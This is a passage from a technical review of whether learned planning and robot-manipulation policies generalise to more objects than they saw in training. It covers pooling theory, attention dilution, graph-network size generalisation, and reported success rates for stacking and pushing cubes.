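The search also eases the two-variable limit by handling intermediate steps that the network would otherwise have to tell apart. On a separate set of 100 Logistics problems, the agent with search solved 97, while an agent that used the same input format but chose single actions solved 70.

These policies still largely fail on Sokoban and on Floortile, in which a robot paints tiles and must not trap itself. In both, a single wrong move can make the goal unreachable, and the agents are not allowed to backtrack. The Sokoban result is consistent with Janisch's 89 per cent, because the competition boards are often far larger and Janisch's added only one box. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, the difficulty is the number of possible actions. The hardest problems offer up to 47 million at the start, and listing them takes as long as ten minutes. Aichmüller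 and colleagues suggest that further progress will need models that compose a decision instead of selecting it from a list. Janisch's method does this by choosing an action in parts, but nobody appears to have tried it at that scale.

### What a list of facts leaves out

All these agents receive a complete and correct list of facts. They do not have to find the blocks in an image, notice when one hides another, or decide whether a crooked block still counts as on the one below. The facts also include no distances or angles, so a tower of 488 blocks is as stable as a tower of two.

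Actions in the blocks world also never fail. Unstacking and rebuilding 488 blocks can take 974 moves. If a robot dropped or misplaced a block in one per cent of moves and could not recover, it would complete such a plan about once in 18,000 attempts, even with a perfect policy. A real robot could correct some of its mistakes, but only if it had learned to act in states that these agents never meet, such as a half-collapsed tower.

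## Theory of networks that pool over all objects

The graph networks in the planning experiments pass messages along given relations. A robot often receives only a list of object positions, without relations, and the usual network for such a list lets every object influence every other. It then pools the resulting object vectors, combining them into a single vector by a sum, mean, maximum, minimum or attention-weighted average. This vector has the same length for any number of objects, so the network always produces an output, though not necessarily a correct one.

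Haramati and colleagues construct a network that accepts any number of objects and ignores their order, but can give the wrong value for scenes with more than two objects. In a simple case of their example, the right value of a scene is the mean of one number per object. The network instead adds only the two smallest numbers and divides by the number of objects. For two objects with the numbers 0.2 and 0.4, both calculations give 0.3. With a third object at 0.9, the right value is 0.5 but the network gives 0.2. Training on one or two objects could never reveal the fault, because the network is always right about those scenes.

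### Sums, means and extremes

Suppose each cube on a table has a "closeness" to the robot's gripper. One cube is right beside the gripper and has a closeness of 1, while all the others have 0.2. The four simple kinds of pooling respond differently to added cubes:

| Pooling | 3 cubes | 10 cubes | 30 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
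| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The sum soon leaves the range it had in training. The mean stays in range, but the near cube has less and less effect on it. Without that cube the mean would be 0.2, so the cube's presence is harder to detect when the mean is 0.23 than when it is 0.47. The maximum changes only if an even closer cube arrives, but larger sets tend to contain more extreme members. If closeness were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average maximum would rise from 0.75 with three cubes to 0.97 with thirty.

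The right kind of pooling depends on the task. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, first consider which inputs of different sizes should count as the same. For example, adding zeros might change nothing, which suits a sum, or duplicating every element might change nothing, which suits a mean. A model then transfers across sizes if it respects this equivalence and is continuous, so that inputs of different sizes that are close to each other get similar outputs.

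For example, a network that estimates how many cubes are still out of place should double its answer when every cube is duplicated, so a mean alone would be wrong. A network that estimates the cubes' average distance from their goals should give the same answer as before. In the green-block task, a blue block at the far end of the table should not affect the result, and it won't affect a sum if the network gives it a vector of zeros. But if the blue block is on top of the green one, it changes the right action, so the network must not give it a vector of zeros.

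### Outside the training range

When a pooled vector leaves its training range, the result depends on how the next layers extrapolate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, outside the training data, the output of a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, approaches a straight line in any direction away from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks under idealised conditions (infinite width and infinitely small training steps), but in experiments ordinary networks of various depths and widths did the same almost as soon as inputs left the training range. A network that has learned a curve from sums between 1 and 2 will therefore probably continue it as a straight line out to 6.8.

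Xu and colleagues applied this to finding the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. They proved that networks that use sums throughout do not extrapolate well on this task, whereas a one-layer network that ends with a maximum can learn it for all graphs. The second result requires training graphs that vary enough in their largest and smallest numbers of neighbours and in how many nodes have those numbers. A network trained only on rings, where every node has two neighbours, is not guaranteed to learn the task for all graphs, even if it ends with a maximum.

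Shortest paths show why the choice of pooling matters so much. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates each node's distance from the source:

new distance of u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance of v + length of the edge from v to u)

If the network already takes a minimum over neighbours, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear and so extrapolates well. Summing over neighbours instead means it must learn a nonlinear function to approximate the minimum, and that function is likely to fail on larger numbers. Xu and colleagues suggest building the nonlinear steps into the network or its inputs, so that the learned parts can be nearly linear. A sum is sometimes the right choice, as with the gravitational pulls on a planet, which do add up. In that task, they improved extrapolation by supplying each pull's nonlinear dependence on distance as an input.

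*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns the shortest-path argument into a guarantee for graphs of any size. They train a network with minimum pooling on a few specially chosen small graphs and penalise every nonzero weight. If the training loss is close enough to its lowest possible value, the network must carry out a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps, with an error proportional to the remaining gap. The result is strong, but it depends on a short algorithm that the designers knew in advance. Because the number of steps is fixed, the network still cannot find a path with more edges than steps.

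### How softmax attention spreads out

Attention gives each object a score and takes an average weighted by those scores. The usual formula, softmax, gives object i the weight

e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score of j) over all objects j

Suppose one relevant object scores 3 points above each of the others. Its weight among n objects is then e³/(e³ + n − 1), which is 0.91 for three objects, 0.69 for ten and 0.41 for thirty. With thirty objects, the irrelevant ones get most of the weight in the average, even though the relevant object's lead is the same. To keep a weight of 0.91 among thirty objects, that lead would have to grow from 3 to about 5.7. The lead needed to keep a given weight grows with the logarithm of the number of objects.

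*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that no amount of training stops attention weights from shrinking towards zero as the number of items, n, grows. If the highest and lowest attention scores are never more than s apart, every weight lies between e^(−s)/n and e^s/n. A transformer with a finite set of possible input items always has such a limit on its scores. The proof only needs the inputs to stay within a bounded region, so it also applies to cubes on a table of fixed size.

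The theorem concerns very large n, and thirty objects may be too few to cause a problem. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores was 5.7, which is enough in principle to give one object among thirty 0.91 of the weight. But training may not produce such a gap when a smaller one is enough. Veličković and colleagues point out that the training signal to push scores further apart may vanish once the weights are sharp, and with three objects a lead of 3 already makes them fairly sharp.

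They tested the effect on a network with a single attention step, which had to report the class of the highest-priority item in a set. After training on sets of up to 16 items, its accuracy fell as follows:

| Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 32 | 97.1% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
| 256 | 81.3% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

With ten classes, 12.4 per cent is little better than guessing. Yet doubling the number of items lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, and a tenfold increase, comparable to going from three cubes to thirty, lowered it by 9 to 17 points. If a robot policy trained on three cubes fails with six, dilution alone is unlikely to be the reason.

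One remedy is to sharpen the weights by lowering the temperature, the number that divides the scores. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature according to how spread out the weights were. This raised accuracy from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent at 1,024 items, but only from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent at 16,384. They warn that a temperature of zero, where only the top-scoring item counts, can make results worse because that item may be the wrong one.

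Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, explains how the wrong item can get the highest score. In the same task, each class of item had a constant error in its score, between 2 and 6 thousandths of the priority range. Among 16 items, two priorities are rarely that close, so training does not correct the error. Among thousands they often are, and at zero temperature the networks were right on only 36.3 per cent of sets of 4,096. The gaps between cubes' distances from the gripper also shrink as the number of cubes grows. If the distances are uniformly distributed between zero and one metre, the nearest cube is on average 25 centimetres closer than the second nearest with three cubes, but only 3 centimetres closer with thirty.

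Mohsenvand addresses this by comparing the items directly. The network counts how many others outrank each item and picks the item with a count of zero. After training on at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95 per cent of sets at every size up to 16,384. This removes the problem for finding a maximum, but the network must store a vector for every pair of items. The task is also much simpler than manipulation, because the priorities are given exactly and one comparison rule determines the answer.

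### A guarantee for attention-weighted averages

Haramati and colleagues prove a positive result about attention for reinforcement learning. It concerns the exact Q-function, Q*, which gives the Q-value of action a when N objects are in states s₁ to s_N. They assume that Q* has the form

Q*(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v*(sⱼ, a)

Here v*(sⱼ, a) is a value for object j alone. The weight wᵢⱼ is the attention from object i to object j. It equals a positive score for the pair, α*(sᵢ, sⱼ, a), divided by the sum of object i's scores for all objects. The functions v* and α* must be the same for every N.

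The learned Q-function has the same form, with its own v and α. Suppose that, for every scene of up to M objects, its value is within ε of the right one and each of its attention weights is within δ. Then with k more objects its error is at most

3ε + (3(M + k) + 2)δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ).

For an agent trained on up to three objects (M = 3) and tested on five (k = 2), the bracket is 17. If every attention weight is within 0.01, the second term is 0.17 of the largest possible value. Even if ε were zero, the agent could be sure of choosing the best action only if that action's value exceeded the next best by twice the error, or 0.34 of the largest possible value. By comparison, with the discount factor of 0.98 that Haramati and colleagues used, wasting a step typically reduces the value by only about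 2 per cent.

The theorem also covers only k up to M − 1, a limit that comes from the proof in the paper's appendix. With one object the attention weight is always 1, so v must be within ε of v* for every object. For a larger scene, the proof divides the objects other than i into two groups, each small enough to form a scene of at most M objects together with i. Each group adds at most δ to the error in a weight. Two groups of M − 1 plus object i make 2M − 1 objects, so training on scenes of up to three objects covers scenes of up to five. Covering scenes of 30 objects would require M to be at least 16.

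Applying the appendix's lemmas directly gives a smaller bound. Each of the M + k weights is off by at most 2δ and multiplies a value of at most 1/(1 − γ), so the error is at most ε + 2(M + k)δ/(1 − γ). In the example, this reduces 0.17 to 0.10. The same argument works with more than two groups, which removes the limit on k, but the bound then grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. For a network trained on three objects, the attention term would be 0.18 of the largest value with six objects, 0.72 with twelve and 4.5 with thirty, though the last figure is useless because no error can exceed the largest value.

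As stated, the theorem does not cover the largest tests by Haramati and colleagues, which used six cubes and, in a sorting task, twelve. They note that the average reward fell roughly linearly as they added cubes, consistent with a bound that grows linearly. This is weak support, because an upper bound on errors in value does not predict how much reward the agent will collect.

### What the assumption leaves out

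The assumption about Q* is a more serious limitation than the range of k. With one object, the formula reduces to Q* = v*, so v* is the value an object would have if it were alone. The formula makes the value of a full scene an average of these solo values, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them. But a single robot arm has to move cubes one after another, and the delay for later cubes can make the true value lower than that.

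Suppose the reward at each step is the share of cubes at their goals, the discount factor is 0.98, and each cube takes ten steps to deliver. A cube on its own is worth 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, of the largest possible value. With two cubes, the second arrives after twenty steps, so the scene is worth the average of 0.82 and 0.67, which is 0.74. If the arm starts towards the first cube and has to come back a step for the second, that action is worth 0.82 for the first cube alone and 0.78 for the second alone. Any weighted average of these two values is at least 0.78, which is higher than the true value of 0.74. With thirty cubes, the true value falls to 0.15, but the weighted average is still at least 0.78.

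A Q-function can rank actions correctly even when its values are wrong, as the relational tree did when an extra block made its values too high. That may be why attention-based agents can do better than this example suggests. Ranking becomes harder when cubes obstruct each other. One task in the same paper has a corridor only one cube wide, and the agent cannot pull a cube back out. Each cube could reach its goal alone, but the task becomes impossible if the wrong one goes in first, and averaging the values each cube would have alone does not capture this. Haramati and colleagues describe their assumption as suited to tasks in which the agent applies a similar procedure to each object.

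They also prove two variants. In the first, Q* is a plain average of solo values, without attention. The error then stays below ε for any number of objects, but the objects cannot affect each other. The second drops the condition on attention weights and instead requires the solo values of any two objects to differ by at least a fixed amount. At most five values can all be at least a quarter of the range apart, and even then the bound is 275ε. Thirty values have to be much closer together, so this guarantee also weakens as the number of objects grows.

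### Surroundings that stay alike

A graph network can fail on larger graphs even when a network of the same kind could solve the task at every size. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) trace this to local patterns in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*. After one round of messages, a node's vector can reflect its own features and how many neighbours of each kind it has. After two rounds, it can also reflect the same information about each neighbour, and so on. Nodes with the same pattern always get the same output, but a large enough network can assign any output to each distinct pattern.

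Training on small graphs therefore determines a network's outputs only for patterns that occur in small graphs. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if every large graph contains at least one new pattern, some network solves the task perfectly on the small graphs but has arbitrarily large error on all the large ones. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network, so they also ran experiments.

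The experiments used random graphs in which each pair of nodes had the same chance of a link. A frozen network with random weights generated the target outputs, so a solution that worked at every size was certain to exist. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and a 30 per cent chance of each link, which gave each node 12 to 15 neighbours on average. Error rose as the test graphs grew towards 150 nodes, where the same chance gives about 45 neighbours. The networks generalised much better when the researchers lowered the chance to keep the average number of neighbours constant. On test graphs with 100 nodes, error was smallest when the chance was 15 per cent, which gives about 15 neighbours.

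Pooling over all objects is the extreme case, because it makes every object a neighbour of every other. If the network adds up its messages, each new object changes the pattern around all the existing ones. Blocks linked only by "on" are close to the opposite extreme. Each has at most one block directly above it and one directly below, so many patterns in a large scene already occur in small ones. This probably helps explain how planning networks trained on at most 20 blocks could handle 488.

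A learned policy is therefore most likely to generalise to a new number of objects if the parts of each object's surroundings that it depends on stay similar as the number grows. Cubes on a table of fixed size get closer together as more are added, so they may not meet this condition. On a table one metre square, a randomly placed cube has on average about 0.06 others within ten centimetres when there are three cubes and 0.9 when there are thirty. Adding cubes to the same table thus tests the policy on a denser scene as well as on a larger number of objects.

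The designer can reduce the change by choosing what the policy receives. Mattes and colleagues pool over neighbouring cubes with a minimum, so an obstacle five centimetres away produces the same score whether there are three objects or thirty. But some decisions depend on more than nearby objects, such as which cube has to go first in a long chain of cubes that block one another. A graph network needs more rounds of message passing to connect distant objects, and each round also distinguishes more patterns, some of which were not in the training data. Yehudai and colleagues found that deeper networks generalised less well to larger graphs, but that adding even one labelled example from the larger graphs to the training set helped significantly.

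## Robot manipulation with known object positions

Unlike the planning agents, a robot arm has to grasp each block and put it down without knocking the others over. Several groups have tested whether learned policies for robot arms generalise to more objects, using simulators that supply the exact position and velocity of every cube. The policies generalise well when the extra cubes are distractors, but much less well when each extra cube has its own goal.

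### One cube among distractors

Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, trained a simulated three-fingered robot, the TriFinger, to bring one of three identical cubes to a goal. The goal description includes the identifier of the cube to be moved. In one task the goal is on the floor, and in the other it can also be in the air. The score is the share of the goal's volume that the cube overlaps at the end of the episode, and the task looks solved at a score of about 80 per cent.

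Their linear relation network compares each object only with the goal. A small network g receives the description of one object, either a cube or a finger, together with the goal, and returns a vector. The linear relation network adds up the vectors for all K objects, applies a linear map f, and rescales the result so that its entries have a fixed mean and spread, a step called layer normalisation:

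z = LayerNorm( f( g(o₁, goal) + … + g(o_K, goal) ) )

Another network chooses the finger movements from z. With nine cubes and three fingers, g makes 12 comparisons. A second version compares all pairs of items, which takes 169 comparisons.

The agents trained with two distractors and were then tested with zero to nine. Both relation networks performed as well as in training at every count. An agent with an attention module got worse whenever the number of cubes changed, and failed completely with more than two extra cubes. Diluted attention weights can't fully explain these failures, because the agent also failed when the researchers removed cubes.

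The relation networks probably succeed because they learn to ignore distractors. Since g receives each object together with the goal, it can use the identifiers to distinguish the cube to move from the distractors. Mambelli and colleagues found that the vectors for distractors were much shorter than those for the fingers and the target cube, so adding more distractors changed the sum very little.

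Layer normalisation also matters. An agent that used a mean instead still learned the task but got worse as cubes were added. If distractors contributed nothing, going from three cubes to ten would shrink the mean by more than half, because the same total would be averaged over 13 objects instead of six. Layer normalisation removes such changes of scale.

The linear version needed only one distractor in training to generalise well, while the all-pairs version needed two. When z had 100 numbers instead of the standard 25, the agent did slightly better at the training count but lost about 20 per cent with nine distractors.

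Mambelli and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks generally fail when the number of objects changes. Their evidence is narrower, because they tested a single attention module as a stand-in for earlier methods, although they searched more than 550 settings for a better version of it. The all-pairs relation network is also a kind of graph network, and it generalised well.

They also suggest that an agent with this skill could handle goals for several cubes one at a time. The experiment does not test this. The reward depends only on the target cube, so the agent is not penalised for moving distractors and is not trained to leave finished cubes in place.

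In *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in a two-dimensional simulated world without a robot arm. Their agent follows instructions such as "grasp red cat" or "grow green animal", where growing an animal means bringing it food or water. The policy uses Deep Sets, an architecture that processes each object with the same small network, adds up the results and computes the output from the sum.

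After training with three objects, the agent kept a reasonable success rate with up to ten, but only on instructions it had trained on. On new combinations, such as "grasp red tree" for an agent that had learned about red things and trees separately, success fell quickly as the number of objects grew. According to Karch and colleagues, the policy is sensitive because the sum changes with the number of objects, and they suggest varying that number during training. Some of the extra objects may have made the task easier, since an instruction to grasp any animal is easier to follow when there are several.

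### Stacking one more block

In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019) gave every block a goal position. Their agent controls a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper and builds a tower from 5-centimetre blocks. At each step it earns a point for every block within 5 centimetres of its goal, and an extra reward term encourages it to move its hand away from a finished tower. The policy is a graph network in which every block sends attention-weighted messages to every other block for three rounds.

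The researchers trained agents successfully with a curriculum that started with one block and added another each time the agent mastered the current number. Agents that started with six blocks learned nothing useful, and neither did agents given a random number of blocks, from one to six, in each episode.

| Blocks in the tower | Success after training at that height | Total training steps |
|---|---|---|
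| 4 | 93% | 23 million |
| 5 | 84% | 27 million |
| 6 | 75% | 30 million |

The agent had practised at each height before the test, so none of these results is zero-shot. The fifth and sixth blocks took only 3 to 4 million steps each, which shows that the agent reused what it had learned. The hardest transition was from one block to two.

Success also fell more than the extra blocks alone would explain. The agent completed 75 per cent of the six-block towers, but it would have completed about 90 per cent if each block had the same independent chance of success as in a four-block tower.

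Li and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer separately. A policy trained on towers of N blocks could build a tower of N + 1, but success dropped considerably at N + 2. The policies were more successful with extra blocks when the goal spread them over two or three towers. This suggests that part of the difficulty was keeping a taller tower stable, not handling more objects. The tests with several towers used up to nine blocks, but the paper charts those results without giving exact values.

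Training with more blocks did not always help. An agent trained on four-block towers did better on pyramids of five and six blocks than one trained on six-block towers. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent trained on six-block towers had become too specialised in stacking blocks straight up, whereas a pyramid requires placing a block across two others.

The number of message rounds mattered more as the towers grew. With one round instead of three, the success rate was 90 per cent at four blocks but only 40 per cent at six, even after 55 million steps. The researchers think information about the stability of several blocks needs more rounds to spread.

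Most failures were physical. Sometimes the agent knocked a block off the table and out of reach, or a finished tower fell with too little time left to rebuild it. When the next block lay close to the tower, the hand sometimes swung back and forth without picking it up, perhaps because reaching for the block risked toppling the tower.

### Direct tests of a fixed-length list

In robotics, the counterpart of a propositional representation is a fixed-length list of numbers in which each place belongs to a particular object. Few studies test such a list at new object counts. The most direct test is in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which compares the list with Deep Sets and attention.

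A simulated robot arm has to push cubes to goals or flip switches to given settings. The agents trained with three objects, were tested with one to six, and were scored on whether they completed the whole task. The researchers padded the fixed list with zeros to make room for six objects.

The fixed-list agent learned to flip three switches and did reasonably well with fewer, but failed completely with more than three. This would be expected from padding, which leaves the weights for the fourth place untrained. The agent never learned to push three cubes, so the cube task provides no evidence of how its policy would generalise. Poor exploration does not fully explain that failure, because the agent's success rate was still close to zero when Zhou and colleagues gave it 5,000 demonstrations of the three-cube task to imitate, while an attention network reached nearly 100 per cent.

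In most tests, the two set-based agents matched or beat a hand-designed controller that handles one object at a time, using a separate learned policy for each kind of subtask. The controller is a useful comparison because input size does not cause it problems, although it can still knock one cube away while moving another. With six switches, both set-based agents clearly outperformed it.

In the main pushing experiments, Zhou and colleagues turned off collisions between cubes to make training easier, so cubes passed through each other and an extra cube could not block another's path. With collisions on, success fell by about 15 per cent for all methods, and attention often did better than Deep Sets.

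A larger Deep Sets network was better at pushing three cubes, the number it was trained on, but worse with five or six. Larger networks showed the same pattern in the TriFinger experiments. Choosing a network by its score with the number of objects used in training can therefore favour one that generalises less well.

Zhou and colleagues' attention agent handled up to six objects in the switch and cube tasks and did badly only when a single object was left, which conflicts with the results of Mambelli and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues attach each object's goal to its description before the attention step, whereas in Mambelli and colleagues' TriFinger module the goal is a separate item that attention has to match to the right cube. Neither group tested whether this explains the conflicting results, and they also used different robots and learning algorithms.

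Other studies include fixed-list baselines but provide less evidence about generalisation. One of them, *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022), uses a planner with a learned world model instead of a learned policy. With a graph network as the model, its pick-and-place scores stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 for two to six objects. On stacking, the score fell from 0.91 with two objects to 0.27 with three and 0.02 with four, so using a model that could accept more objects was not enough for stacking them.

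| Study | Fixed list at the training count | Fixed list at higher counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, switches | Learned the task | Failed completely |
| Zhou and colleagues, cubes | Did not learn the task | Uninformative |
| Li and colleagues | Did not learn six-block towers | Not tested |
| Karch and colleagues | Learned less well than Deep Sets | Cannot accept more objects |
| Mambelli and colleagues | Training cost rose exponentially with the number of cubes | Cannot accept more objects |
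| *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* | 0.83 on pick-and-place with four objects, against 0.97 for the graph network | Not reported |

These studies give good evidence that a fixed list makes tasks with several objects harder to learn. They give much less evidence about generalisation to different numbers of objects. Only the switch task takes a fixed-list policy that has learned its training task and tests it with more objects. Even there, the empty places always came last in the list. A stronger baseline would scatter the three switches over all six places during training.

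In a related comparison from driving, *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested Deep Sets against fully connected networks and several other designs. Deep Sets did best overall and mostly kept its performance when trained only on scenes with at most six surrounding vehicles. The differences between the methods shrank in dense traffic, where a car has little room to manoeuvre whatever its policy.

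### Published object counts in 2026

In November 2026, Mattes and colleagues surveyed the object counts in published work on manipulation. Their main comparison covers methods that learn the manipulation itself instead of having a planner or script move the arm. It includes only tasks where the robot is real or in a physics simulator and every object has a goal. Within this comparison, they found no published whole-task success with more than eight objects, apart from their own method, which works on one selected cube at a time.

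The results with eight objects come from an offline benchmark, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Three of the benchmark's five goals involve rearranging eight cubes, and two involve stacking them. The best published method, SHARSA (2025), completes 36 per cent of episodes averaged over the five goals. Since it almost never succeeds at stacking, its average on the three rearrangement goals must be about 60 per cent. With ten times as much data, its average over all five goals was lower, at 21 per cent. Another 2025 method, DQC, reaches 34 per cent.

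These agents also trained with eight cubes, so their scores don't measure generalisation to a new count. Neither do scores on the smaller versions of the benchmark, which use a separate policy for each number of cubes. Learning to handle several cubes is evidently hard even when their number doesn't change, since the best baseline on these smaller versions averages 68 per cent with one cube, 40 per cent with two, 4 per cent with three and zero with four.

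The published record is lower for policies that face more objects than in training. According to Mattes and colleagues, earlier methods that learn the manipulation itself generalise to at most six objects. A 2026 hierarchical method from Haramati's group, trained on three cubes with known object states, completed 83 per cent of rearrangement tasks with three cubes and 26 per cent with six. If the cubes had been independent and the chance of success per cube had stayed the same, it would have completed about 69 per cent with six, so the extra cubes also made each placement less reliable. The survey tables omit the work of Zhou and colleagues, which does not raise the limit because its tests also went from three objects to six.

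Ranking methods by object count can mislead, because studies also differ in their training rewards and scoring. A 2019 stacking agent completed 79 per cent of four-block towers when trained with an incremental reward, but none with a binary one. PAIR (2022) has a reported success rate of 95.5 per cent with six cubes, well above the 75 per cent that Li and colleagues achieved, but its score counts only whether one target cube reaches its goal.

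Higher counts do exist, but Mattes and colleagues point out that each relaxes at least one condition:

- Janisch's graph-network agent rearranged up to 30 blocks in a world without physics.
- IL-GNN (2022) handled up to 40 objects by choosing the start and end of a scripted pick-and-place movement. Its average score of 0.75 gives credit for partly finished tasks.
- Blocks Assemble! (2022) built 91 per cent of its 16-block structures using virtual grippers, which move blocks without grasping them. A structure could be in the wrong place or turned the wrong way and still count.
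- Transporter (2020) packed 18 boxes with a scripted movement. Its score of 0.98 is the share of the boxes' volume inside the target zone.
- QT-Opt (2018) used real arms to pick objects out of a bin of 28, but the objects had no goal positions.

Scripted movements remove much of the physical difficulty, but the agent still has to decide which object to move and where. *REAP* (October 2026) combines a learned policy with search and a motion planner. After training with at most 14 objects, it solved 95.9 per cent of 300 tabletop problems within five minutes each. It also solved every test problem with 16 objects on a confined shelf.

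The policy did much worse in another environment, where objects block the agent's access. It solved problems with up to 14 blocking objects, the most it had seen in training, but none of the benchmark problems with 18 and only 39 per cent of 72 other layouts with 18. These larger layouts appear to require breaking the task into subproblems, which the policy had not learned to do.

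## Policies learned from pixels

A policy that works from camera images has to find the objects before it can move them. But an image has the same number of pixels however many objects it shows, so even a network that never divides the scene into objects can run at any count. *EC-Diffuser* (Qi, Haramati and colleagues, 2024) tested two such networks on pushing cubes to goals. After training with three cubes, the networks placed at most 17 per cent of the cubes at any count from one to six, including three. Because they never learned the training task, we can't infer from this test how a policy of this kind would generalise.

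Most work on generalising to different numbers of objects from pixels starts with a vision model that splits the image into objects. The two main kinds, slot-based and particle-based models, learn to do this without labels by reconstructing the image from a small set of vectors.

### Slots

Locatello and colleagues introduced slot attention in 2020. An image network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each small region. The slots start as random vectors. Each region's attention is split among the slots, with the largest share going to the slot that matches best, and each slot is updated from an average of the regions, weighted by their attention to it. After a few rounds, a decoder redraws the image from the slots alone. The whole model is trained to reduce the error in the redrawn image.

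Each region's attention weights sum to one across the slots, so every object is assigned to some slot. If a scene has more objects than slots, two objects share a slot, or one merges with the table. All slots follow the same update rule, so a designer can add more after training, but the model may then split one object between two slots. Mattes and colleagues cite Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) and Krimmel and colleagues (2024) on how slot models depend on the number of slots.

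Spare slots don't guarantee that objects will be separated cleanly either. Haramati and colleagues trained a model with ten slots and used it for a robot arm that had to push coloured cubes to goals. With one cube, the policy did as well as it did with their preferred vision model. With two cubes, its success rate was about zero, because the slot model often put both cubes in one slot. The agent learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their goals, which is sensible if it can infer only one position for the pair. Several training runs failed to produce a slot model that consistently put the cubes in separate slots.

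Qi and colleagues later gave slots from the same model to a different policy, which succeeded in 36 per cent of episodes with two cubes and 26 per cent with three. With particles, the same policy architecture reached 92 and 89 per cent. But slots did better in a simulated kitchen, where the robot completed an average of 3.34 of four tasks with slots and 3.03 with particles. Merging may have done less harm there because most of the kitchen's objects, such as switches and cupboard doors, stay in place and rarely end up side by side. Qi and colleagues could not tell from the slots why they worked better.

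### Particles

Deep latent particles (Daniel and Tamar, 2022) represent an image as a set of particles, each describing a small region. In the version that Haramati and colleagues used in 2024, each particle has ten numbers: two for its position, two for the size of its region, one for depth, one for transparency and four for appearance. The decoder draws each region separately and pastes it into place. With 24 particles, an image of 128 by 128 pixels becomes 240 numbers. The model makes surplus particles transparent.

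A particle covers only its own surroundings and has just four numbers for appearance, so it can hardly describe two cubes at once. However, the model often uses several particles for one object, because nothing prevents it from doing so. When Haramati and colleagues trained the model only on cubes and then showed it long blocks, it drew each block as a row of cubes. It also uses several particles for the robot arm. Because particles don't match objects one to one, the theorem on attention-weighted averages, which assumes one vector per object, does not strictly cover a policy that works on particles.

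Particle-based models are less likely to run out of particles than slot-based models are to run out of slots, because they have more of them. The designer can also increase the number of particles at test time, as in the 2026 successor to this work.

### From three cubes to six

The 2024 agent receives images of the table from two cameras, one in front and one at the side, and a second pair of images showing the goal. These four images give it four sets of 24 particles. The input does not specify which particle in the front view matches which in the side view, or which cube in the current images corresponds to which in the goal images.

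The Entity Interaction Transformer first lets the particles of the current scene exchange information across both views. Each of them then receives information from the goal particles, so the network can match the red cube to its goal position. The current particles exchange information once more, and an attention-weighted average reduces them to one vector, from which a small network computes the arm movement. The value network has the same design but also receives the proposed action as an extra particle. When Haramati and colleagues added the action only at the end, the image-based agent failed to learn in the time allowed.

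They trained the agent with three cubes, each episode drawing three colours from a set of six. They then ran the frozen policy 400 times at each count:

| Cubes | Whole-task success | Cubes at their goals | Whole-task success if cubes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| 3 (training) | 83.8% | 94.2% | 83.6% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% | 69.2% |
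| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% | 51.6% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% | 31.8% |

If the agent had still placed 94.2 per cent of cubes, whole-task success with six would have been about 70 per cent. The fall from 84 to 70 per cent is therefore due to having more cubes to place. The larger fall, from 70 to 40 per cent, occurs because the agent places each cube less reliably.

Haramati and colleagues found that an extra cube hurt performance much less when the agent had trained with more cubes. They measured how far the worst-placed cube ended up from its goal. For an agent trained on three cubes, adding a fourth increased this distance by half. For an agent trained on two, adding a third nearly quadrupled it, and for an agent trained on one, adding a second made it about 15 times as large. An agent trained on one cube has no reason to learn to tell cubes apart or keep them from colliding. Haramati and colleagues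 suggest that three cubes also produce many more situations than two in which one cube gets in another's way.

The trained agent needs only images, but its training also relied on the true positions of the cubes, which the simulator used to compute the reward. When the reward was computed from particles instead, success fell from 97 to 77 per cent with two cubes and from 92 to 58 per cent with three, with agents trained separately for each number of cubes. Haramati and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the particles and to cubes hiding one another from a camera.

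The vision model was also trained on scenes with more cubes than the policy was. It learned from 600,000 images of a table with six cubes that a randomly moving arm had pushed around. In the tests with four to six cubes, the policy therefore has to extrapolate, but the vision model does not.

### Twelve cubes without a score

In another demonstration, both parts had to extrapolate. Haramati and colleagues took an agent trained on a red, a green and a blue cube and gave it a goal image with three cubes of different colours. The table held twelve cubes, four of each colour. The agent pushed the cubes into groups around the goal position for their colour.

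The paper shows this in pictures and video but gives no success rate, so we can't tell how often it worked. The task is also easier in one way than placing six cubes. Four cubes cannot occupy one position, so the agent only has to gather them, and an error of a few centimetres doesn't matter. The paper does establish that a vision model trained on six cubes can produce usable particles for twelve, on a table mostly covered by cubes.

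### New colours and shapes

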